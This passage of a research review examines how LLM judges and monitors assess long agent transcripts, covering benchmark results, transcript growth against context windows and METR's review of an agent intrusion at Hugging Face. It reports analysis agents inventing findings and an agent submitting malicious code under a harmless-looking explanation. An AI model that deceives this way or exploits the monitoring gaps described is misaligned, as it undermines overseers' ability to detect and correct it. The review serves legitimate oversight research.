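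The study also gave judges the reference from a different item, which is close to the control needed for the monitor example. On hard requests with plans by Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini scored 78.9% with the right reference, 78.9% with the wrong one and 84.6% with none. Gemini apparently marked differently when it was given any reference, whatever its content. QwQ-32B scored about 84.5% in all three conditions, but in the main results the right reference had raised its score to 87.5% on the same kind of plans. The control therefore doesn't establish how much QwQ gains from a reference.

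Even the best judge reached only 82.8% on hard requests, although it had the reference and mostly had to compare two short lists. The marking scale causes some of this gap. If a plan includes two of three required tools, the program gives 0.67 for coverage, but the closest mark the judge can give is 0.5. The program is also imperfect. It agreed with a human annotator on 92.7% of marks overall but only 82.5% for arguments, where it penalised harmless extras. More reasoning did not help. Switching QwQ-32B's reasoning on or off changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points in 24 comparisons.

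### Missing state

AJ-Bench has 155 tasks and 516 recorded runs. The judge must decide whether each run, or each item in a search result, is correct. One version of the judge only reads the record, while the other can also browse the web, open files, query databases or look at the finished document, after the researchers replay the agent's actions to restore the final state.

The evidence missing from the record varies by task. In one search task, an agent had to name films released on the same day in China and the United States. Its report gave dates and links, but only the linked pages could confirm the dates, and the judge with a browser opened three of those pages. In a file task, an agent had to collect every 2024 date from a folder into one list. The record shows it reading files, writing the list and declaring the task complete, but a judge has to open the files to check whether any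 date is missing. In a presentation task, the agent had to move a picture to the right side of a slide. The record gives the screen coordinates of its clicks, which don't show where the picture ended up.

The table shows F1 scores in percent, averaged over three runs of each judge. The second column shows the score a judge would get by accepting every agent run, calculated from the numbers of successes and failures implied by the study's error rates.

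| Task | Accept every run | GPT-5 mini, reading only | GPT-5 mini, with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, reading only | DeepSeek-V3.2, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | – | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep web search | – | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 62.0 | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 63.9 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Presentations | 66.7 | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
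| Text documents | 66.7 | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets | 66.7 | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |

Access to the environment raised both judges' overall scores by about 13 points. GPT-5 mini gained an average of 24 points on the three kinds of office document, 6 on search, and 4 on files and databases. DeepSeek gained 14, 14 and 9. Five rows include a baseline, which is the score a judge would get by accepting everything. Six of the ten reading-only scores in those rows are below the baseline, and all ten scores with tools are above it.

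These gains are good evidence that missing state causes errors, but tools also give a judge more turns to work. DeepSeek's scores rose as the researchers allowed it more turns, which could reflect more evidence, more computation or both. Increasing reasoning alone helped much less. With tools, GPT-5 mini's score rose by 3.6 points from low to medium effort and then fell by 2.2 at high effort, while DeepSeek did no better with its reasoning mode on.

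A stronger judge can make up for some of the missing facts. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.1 without tools, above GPT-5 mini's 72.4 with them, perhaps because it inferred the outcome from the agent's actions or already knew some of the facts. Across four more judges and three kinds of task, tools raised 11 of the 12 scores but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on files from 69.8 to 62.7. The office results are the least certain because they rest on only 24 to 42 runs per document type. The study's confidence intervals come from repeating the same runs three times, so they don't include the uncertainty from using so few runs.

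Judges still made many errors when they could see the final state. *AJ-Bench* attributes about 56% of DeepSeek's errors on file tasks to misreading tool output, 37% to reasoning wrongly from correct evidence, and only about 7% to missing or badly chosen tool calls. In one case, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder but left one copy of each behind. The judge found these copies, so it had the evidence it needed, and it considered the correct reading of the instruction. It still accepted the run because the agent's reading seemed defensible to it.

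Successful runs are usually shorter, so for the office tasks the researchers chose some long successes and short failures to stop judges from using length as a clue to success. The study did not test whether judges do worse on longer records.

### Defects a judge noticed but did not report

A judge may also notice a problem that never reaches the developer. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined the built-in quality check of an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A program generated the conversations by sampling scenarios, such as a customer who cancels or who mentions an allergy late. The conversations had five to nine customer turns each, so they were far shorter than the runs in LongRCA Bench.

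In one batch, people reading the conversations confirmed nine recurring problem patterns, of which the automated system had caught two. In a second batch, of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects, but the system's pass-or-fail check failed none of the conversations. The second batch includes the first, judging by its numbering, so the system probably caught the two patterns through the judge's log of low scores and not through the pass-or-fail check.

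The check missed the defects because it ignored the judge's quality scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The judge also had scores only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it had no category for an order placed without confirmation or a wrong item in the cart. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with confirmation or the cart. The judge filed 113 of them under brand voice, and none caused the check to fail a conversation.

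Zhang, Wang and Lei conclude that the judge detected most of the defects but could not record them where they would affect the check. They don't establish how many of its notes were correct. Two people independently labelled 80 conversations from the agent's test runs. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and together they flagged 16 (20%), while the judge wrote notes on 57%. If the two sets of conversations are comparable and the annotators missed little, about two thirds of the notes were false alarms, and connecting them directly to the check would block many sound conversations. Both annotators missed some defects, so the share of false alarms could be lower.

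Some of the defects would be hard to judge even with better categories. One customer asked for the total for a flat white, asked two questions about caffeine and then said to confirm the order. To tell whether the agent confirmed the right order at the right price, the judge had to connect the last message with a proposal three turns earlier. That requires the state tracking that *LEAPS* tests, but three turns are far too few to strain any context window. Zhang, Wang and Lei propose showing the judge the state of the cart before and after each turn, and adding new categories on which a conversation can fail. They tested neither change and didn't vary the length of the conversations.

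### Short logs and small differences in length

Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, compared accuracy across log lengths on Who&When. In their method, AgentLocate, a judge proposes the faulty step, three evaluators with different prompts review the proposal, and the judge is then trained on the results. The length comparison used a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, which didn't see the correct answer to the agents' question.

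| Log length in tokens | Logs | Plain prompt, right step | AgentLocate, right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short logs, under 2,000 | 11 | 18.2% | 36.4% |
| Short logs, 2,000–2,500 | 10 | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| Short logs, 2,500–2,900 | 10 | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| Short logs, over 2,900 | 11 | 27.3% | 45.5% |
| Magentic-One, under 3,000 | 6 | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| Magentic-One, 3,000–5,200 | 6 | 0% | 16.7% |
| Magentic-One, 5,200–12,000 | 6 | 0% | 0% |
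| Magentic-One, over 12,000 | 6 | 0% | 0% |

On the short logs, accuracy does not consistently rise or fall with length. This is weak evidence against an effect of length, because most of these logs differ by only about a thousand tokens and each group has only ten or eleven logs. Still, the judge makes most of its errors on short logs. Training removed some of those errors without shortening the logs. AgentLocate found the step in 16 of the 42 short logs, twice as many as the plain prompt.

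AgentLocate found the step containing the error in four of the 24 Magentic-One logs, all among the twelve shorter ones. If length made no difference, that would happen about 5% of the time. Accuracy at naming the responsible agent fell less, from nine of the twelve shorter logs to six of the twelve longer ones. Xia and colleagues suggest that signs of the failure are harder to find in a long history, but the longer logs may also record failures that are harder to locate for other reasons.

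They also found that judges most often erred by blaming an agent that checks or retrieves information late in a run, when an earlier mistake first becomes visible. This delay can occur even in a ten-step log. But those agents also cause many of the real failures, so a judge that had merely learned to suspect them would show the same pattern.

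## Whether transcripts are outgrowing judges' context

A larger context window helps a judge with long transcripts only if they fit inside it, and it cannot fix the errors that judges also make on short ones. If transcripts grow faster than the input a judge can use, developers will have to keep splitting or searching them, however well judges read what fits. Published figures on the length of agents' runs are hard to compare because some count distinct tokens, some count tokens processed, and some give the time a person would need for the task.

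### What the token counts measure

A transcript's length is its number of distinct tokens, counting each message and tool result once. The agent itself processes far more, because at each step the model normally receives the whole history again. If a run has n steps and each adds h tokens, the transcript has nh tokens, but the agent processes

h + 2h + … + nh = hn(n + 1)/2.

If each of the 150 steps in the monitor run adds 400 tokens, the transcript has 60,000 tokens, and the agent processes about 4.5 million in total because it rereads the growing transcript at every step. A judge only has to read the 60,000. A person might need an hour to place the same order, but we can infer little about either token count from that time.

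*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had agents run a simulated startup for one simulated year. Claude Opus 4.6 used 16.7 million tokens per run, but it saw only the last 20 turns of its history at each turn, so that total counts each turn about 20 times. The transcript was therefore at most about 835,000 tokens long, which would fit in a one-million-token window. It was probably shorter, because the total also includes the instructions and notes that the agent reread at every turn.

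The same correction matters for *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), in which agents built financial models in spreadsheets. GPT-5.4 used 27.6 million tokens per task, over 302 messages. If half of those messages came from the model and the history grew steadily, the average prompt had about 180,000 tokens and the final transcript about 360,000. The same estimate gives roughly 260,000 tokens for Opus 4.6 and 100,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All of these would fit in a million-token window.

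A developer who has only usage records can get closer to the true length by leaving out cached text. *WebCoder* (2026), which trains agents to build websites, uses the sum

U = Σ (Pₜ − Cₜ + Oₜ),

where Pₜ is the number of prompt tokens at turn t, Cₜ is the number the system had already stored from earlier turns, and Oₜ is the number the model wrote. If the cache works at every turn, U comes close to the number of distinct tokens. Compaction makes U less accurate, because the model has to process the rewritten history afresh.

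### How long transcripts are

Measurements of distinct tokens range from a few thousand to several million. Raj and colleagues report medians for the judging benchmarks. Other figures come from runs that researchers collected to train or study agents. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) covers command-line work, *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) covers programming, and *IdeaTrail* (2026) covers agents that develop research ideas.

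| Runs | Published | Typical length in tokens | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short logs | May 2025 | 2,400 (median) | – |
| TRAIL | May 2025 | 100,000 (median) | 7.5 million (longest) |
| Command-line work | February 2026 | Under 32,768 (most runs) | – |
| Programming, at most 100 steps | July 2026 | 36,000 (median) | – |
| *IdeaTrail* | July 2026 | 116,000 (mean) | 255,865 (longest) |
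| MegaRCA-Mix | September 2026 | 286,000 (median) | About 880,000 (median of largest third) |
| *WebCoder* | October 2026 | 364,000 (median) | 903,000 (90th percentile), 2.02 million (longest) |

The upper figure for MegaRCA-Mix is converted from megabytes, the only unit Raj and colleagues give for the size of the largest records. The median record is 1.05 MiB (about 1.1 million bytes) and has 286,000 tokens, or about 3.9 bytes per token. At that rate, 3.4 megabytes is about 880,000 tokens. The other four benchmarks in the study have between 3.4 and 4.4 bytes per token, so the true figure could be from about 770,000 to a million.

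Half the records in the largest third are even longer. About eight of the 50 records therefore already nearly fill or overflow a million-token window, although the transcripts inside them are shorter.

Transcript length also depends on the storage format. The 1,170 runs in *IdeaTrail* average 79,000 tokens of message text but 116,000 in the full format, which adds labels and tool descriptions. Only 5.6% of the runs exceed 128,000 tokens when counting message text alone, but 29.7% do in the full format. Logs that copy earlier messages into every later call can be even longer. A developer whose transcripts slightly exceed a judge's context window should first remove this repetition, which can be done without losing any evidence.

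No two rows of the table cover the same tasks, so it can't establish a growth rate, though it seems to show rapid growth. Length appears to double about every 11 months between TRAIL and MegaRCA-Mix, to double every two and a half months between Who&When and *WebCoder*, and to shrink between TRAIL and the July programming runs. Researchers also built some of these sets to collect long runs. Even within software repair, runs average 28 steps in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* and 287 in LongRCA Bench, both from 2026.

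*State of AI* (2026) gives a longer series of request lengths from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. The average request, including the reply, more than tripled in 20 months to over 5,400 tokens by late 2025, doubling about every 13 months. Programming prompts were three to four times as long as general ones. But an agent's run consists of many requests, and the average includes ordinary chat, so transcripts could have grown much faster or more slowly than this.

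### Why a transcript can exceed its agent's window

Suppose an agent's window holds W tokens and each compaction leaves a summary of s tokens. The agent then has room for W − s new tokens before it must compact again. After k compactions and a refilled window, the full transcript has about

T = W + k(W − s)

tokens, not counting the summaries. With a window of 200,000 tokens and summaries of 10,000, five compactions give a transcript of 1.15 million. Nothing in the method limits k, so the transcript can exceed any window, including that of a judge much larger than the agent.

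*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models, shows that a transcript can be much longer than the context its model worked with. To produce training data, its developers had a model answer search questions with at most 100 messages and 100,000 tokens in context. The system kept the instructions and the original question, dropped the oldest messages and had the model write a short summary after each burst of tool calls. It also recorded everything, up to a target of 32,000, 128,000 or 512,000 tokens, so the longest records are about five times the 100,000-token limit.

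In *WebCoder*, the training window is 64,000 tokens, and 97.9% of the 1,556 sessions exceed it. The median session is almost six times as long as the window. These lengths are estimates, because compaction rewrites the history, so the token counts for each turn no longer determine the length of the full transcript.

Developers may keep an agent's working context small even when there is room for more. He et al. varied how many turns of history the agent could see. Three of the four models earned the most with 30 turns and the fourth did best with 20. All four did worse when they could see more turns than that. Each result rests on only three runs, but if the pattern holds more widely, developers will still use compaction as context windows grow.

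Coding tools are also making it easier to work across several context windows. OpenAI planned to make Astra's persistent notes and search over earlier windows the default in Codex within weeks of the model's release. An evaluator has to save the full transcript before compaction removes it.

### When the typical transcript would stop fitting

If typical length is L₀ today and doubles every d months, it reaches a judge's input limit W after

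t = d log₂(W / L₀)

months, provided that the limit stays fixed. A window of 1.05 million tokens with 128,000 reserved for the reply leaves 922,000 for input. From MegaRCA-Mix's median of 286,000, that is 1.7 doublings away.

The best-known measure of agents' progress tracks the difficulty of their tasks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, the horizon was 3.5 minutes for an early version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The longest horizon has doubled about every 197 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

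Later data give similar rates. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on METR's results up to April 2026, shows a doubling time of 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. In March 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts from the month before already felt much too conservative.

The next table assumes that transcripts lengthen at the same rate as METR's horizons, using doubling times of four and seven months. The last column assumes that the judge's input limit also grows, doubling once a year. The formula then becomes

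t = log₂(W / L₀) / (1/d − 1/w),

where w is the doubling time of the limit. If the limit doubles at least as fast as transcripts do, the typical transcript never outgrows it.

| Starting length | Doublings to 922,000 | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months, limit doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36,000 (programming runs) | 4.7 | 19 months | 33 months | 28 months |
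| 286,000 (MegaRCA-Mix) | 1.7 | 7 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| 364,000 (*WebCoder*) | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months | 8 months |

The starting length matters more than the choice between the two doubling times. A developer whose agents fix small bugs could judge whole transcripts for another year and a half even at the faster rate, while one whose agents build websites might have five months.

These dates are for the typical transcript, and the longest ones overflow much earlier. Nearly a tenth of *WebCoder*'s sessions are already above 922,000 tokens. If every session doubled in length, those now above 461,000, probably more than a third of the total, would be too long. Comparing two runs in one prompt halves the room for each, so overflow comes exactly one doubling time earlier. MegaRCA-Mix's median record would then overflow in about three months at the faster rate and five at the slower.

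A judge's effective context can be much shorter than its window, so transcripts can already be too long for it to judge accurately. If a judge stays accurate only up to 128,000 tokens, the median record in MegaRCA-Mix is more than twice its limit. On LongRCA Bench's longest travel-planning transcripts, DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost never found the root error, although most of those transcripts were shorter than 128,000 tokens.

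### Whether length follows task time

All of these dates depend on the assumption that transcripts lengthen as fast as METR's horizons. Suppose instead that length L grows with human task time H as

L = cHᵃ,

where c and a are constants. If H doubles every d months, L doubles every d/a months. With a = 1, length and task time grow together. With a = ½, a task that takes a person four times as long produces a transcript only twice as long, and MegaRCA-Mix's median would take 14 months to reach the limit at the faster rate instead of seven.

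Krumdick and colleagues provide a rough test by recording how long human experts and agents worked on ten of their tasks. Opus 4.6 took its longest time, about 76 minutes, on a lending model for the casino company MGM, which took a person 6.5 hours. It took about 31 minutes on a model of the drug company Merck, which took a person 35 hours. Over all ten tasks, the correlation between human and agent time is −0.21 for Opus and −0.12 for GPT-5.4, so tasks that took people longer did not tend to take the agents longer.

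This is weak evidence against the assumption, because there are only ten tasks, all of one kind, and working time is not the same as transcript length. A wider range of tasks would probably show some relationship, since an agent rarely needs as much text for a two-minute job as for a two-day one. But token totals also differ between models, and on the full set of tasks GPT-5.4 processed about nine times as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also scored higher, so some of the extra tokens may have been useful.

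Developers can also choose how long an agent works. *K2-Horizon* assigned its length targets directly to the search questions. Until a record reached 60% of its target, the system removed the kinds of message that prompt the model to finish. Models trained on such runs may learn to work longer on tasks of the same difficulty, which would lengthen transcripts even if time horizons stopped growing.

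Some transcripts are longer than the task requires. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) cites research in which the extra length of some coding runs came from repeating earlier work rather than from finding the fault. The study of command-line agents likewise found that the longest runs tended to be noisy and less informative as training data. More capable agents might avoid this repetition and produce shorter transcripts for the same task.

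METR's numbers are uncertain for long tasks. Only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more have measured human times, and the rest are estimated. Replacing the old set of tasks with the new one shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although METR tested a somewhat different set of models with each. The horizon also describes the hardest work that the best models can complete in half of their attempts. People will continue to give agents shorter tasks, so the typical transcript could grow more slowly than the horizon.

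### Larger windows, leaner agents and divided work

Most of the recent growth in context windows came from developers catching up with Google. According to *Dynamic System Instructions and Tool Exposure for Efficient Agentic LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 offered about 400,000 tokens and Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered 200,000, or up to a million through cloud providers. Going from 200,000 to a million tokens is 2.3 doublings, enough to offset nine months of growth at the faster rate, but developers can't repeat that gain unless the largest available window grows too.

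The usable part of the context window also grew quickly in 2026, at least for retrieval, as GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol shows. If judges' ability to track changes and diagnose failures improved as quickly, their effective context could grow faster than transcripts for a time.

Shorter prompts make room for fewer extra agent steps than they may seem to. If instructions and tool descriptions take up s tokens and each step adds h, a window of W tokens has room for (W − s)/h steps. *Dynamic System Instructions* cuts s from 220,000 tokens to 1,500 by showing the agent only the tools it needs, and claims that this allows 147 times as many steps. But at the paper's figure of 2,000 tokens per step, a million-token window has room for 390 steps before the change and 499 after. A judge may gain even less, since an evaluator can leave most tool descriptions out of the transcript anyway.

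Other methods prune the history that the agent rereads. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* reports that one of them, AgentDiet, cuts input tokens by 40% to 60% at similar performance, and that hiding old tool results roughly halves the cost of a run. These methods reduce the tokens an agent processes, but they don't change what it does, so the full transcript stays about as long. A judge could read the pruned version instead, but in the monitor run, the supplier's page from step 12 would be an old tool result by step 96, and hiding it would remove the only evidence of the misread price.

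Agents that take fewer or shorter steps produce shorter transcripts. OpenAI's announcement of Astra quotes a customer, Higgsfield AI, that saw up to 20% fewer tokens than with other models. If transcripts shrank by the full 20%, they would outgrow judges' context about a third of a doubling time later, or five to ten weeks. Halving the length of every run would delay that point by only one doubling time, so efficiency has to keep improving to offset continued growth.

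Developers can also divide a task among several agents. If eight agents share the work evenly, each transcript is an eighth as long, which offsets three doublings in length. The combined record is just as large, though, and an error can start in one agent's instruction and appear in another agent's work, as it did in about half of LongRCA Bench's software-repair and command-line runs. To diagnose such an error, the judge needs passages from both transcripts and a way to know which two to compare.

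### How investigators read the Hugging Face record

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI over six days to examine records of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, each covering a single agent's run and often many millions of tokens long.

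If the transcripts averaged only two million tokens, they would total 2.6 billion, or about 2,800 times the 922,000-token limit. Reading them once at Astra's input price would cost about $26,000. OpenAI eventually let the investigators process 400 million tokens a minute, so a single pass could have taken under seven minutes. The investigators used about $400,000 in free credits, which suggests that they did much more than read the transcripts once.

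OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Before any model read a transcript, it found 1,196 of the transcripts with a text search for the message board the agents used. The investigators then gave the material to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed large nested trees of subagents. This system looked for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for people to inspect. To reconstruct events, the investigators also traced messages to the agents that had written and read them.

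This structured reading on a very large scale was unreliable. One analysis agent missed a large amount of the data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious code change that had been submitted with a harmless-looking explanation, but didn't make clear that it was deceptive.

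People could check only part of this work. The analysis agents' reports ran to well over a thousand pages, were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The original messages and snippets of reasoning were difficult to interpret without a lot of context. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that people could not have completed a similar investigation in six days without the agents.
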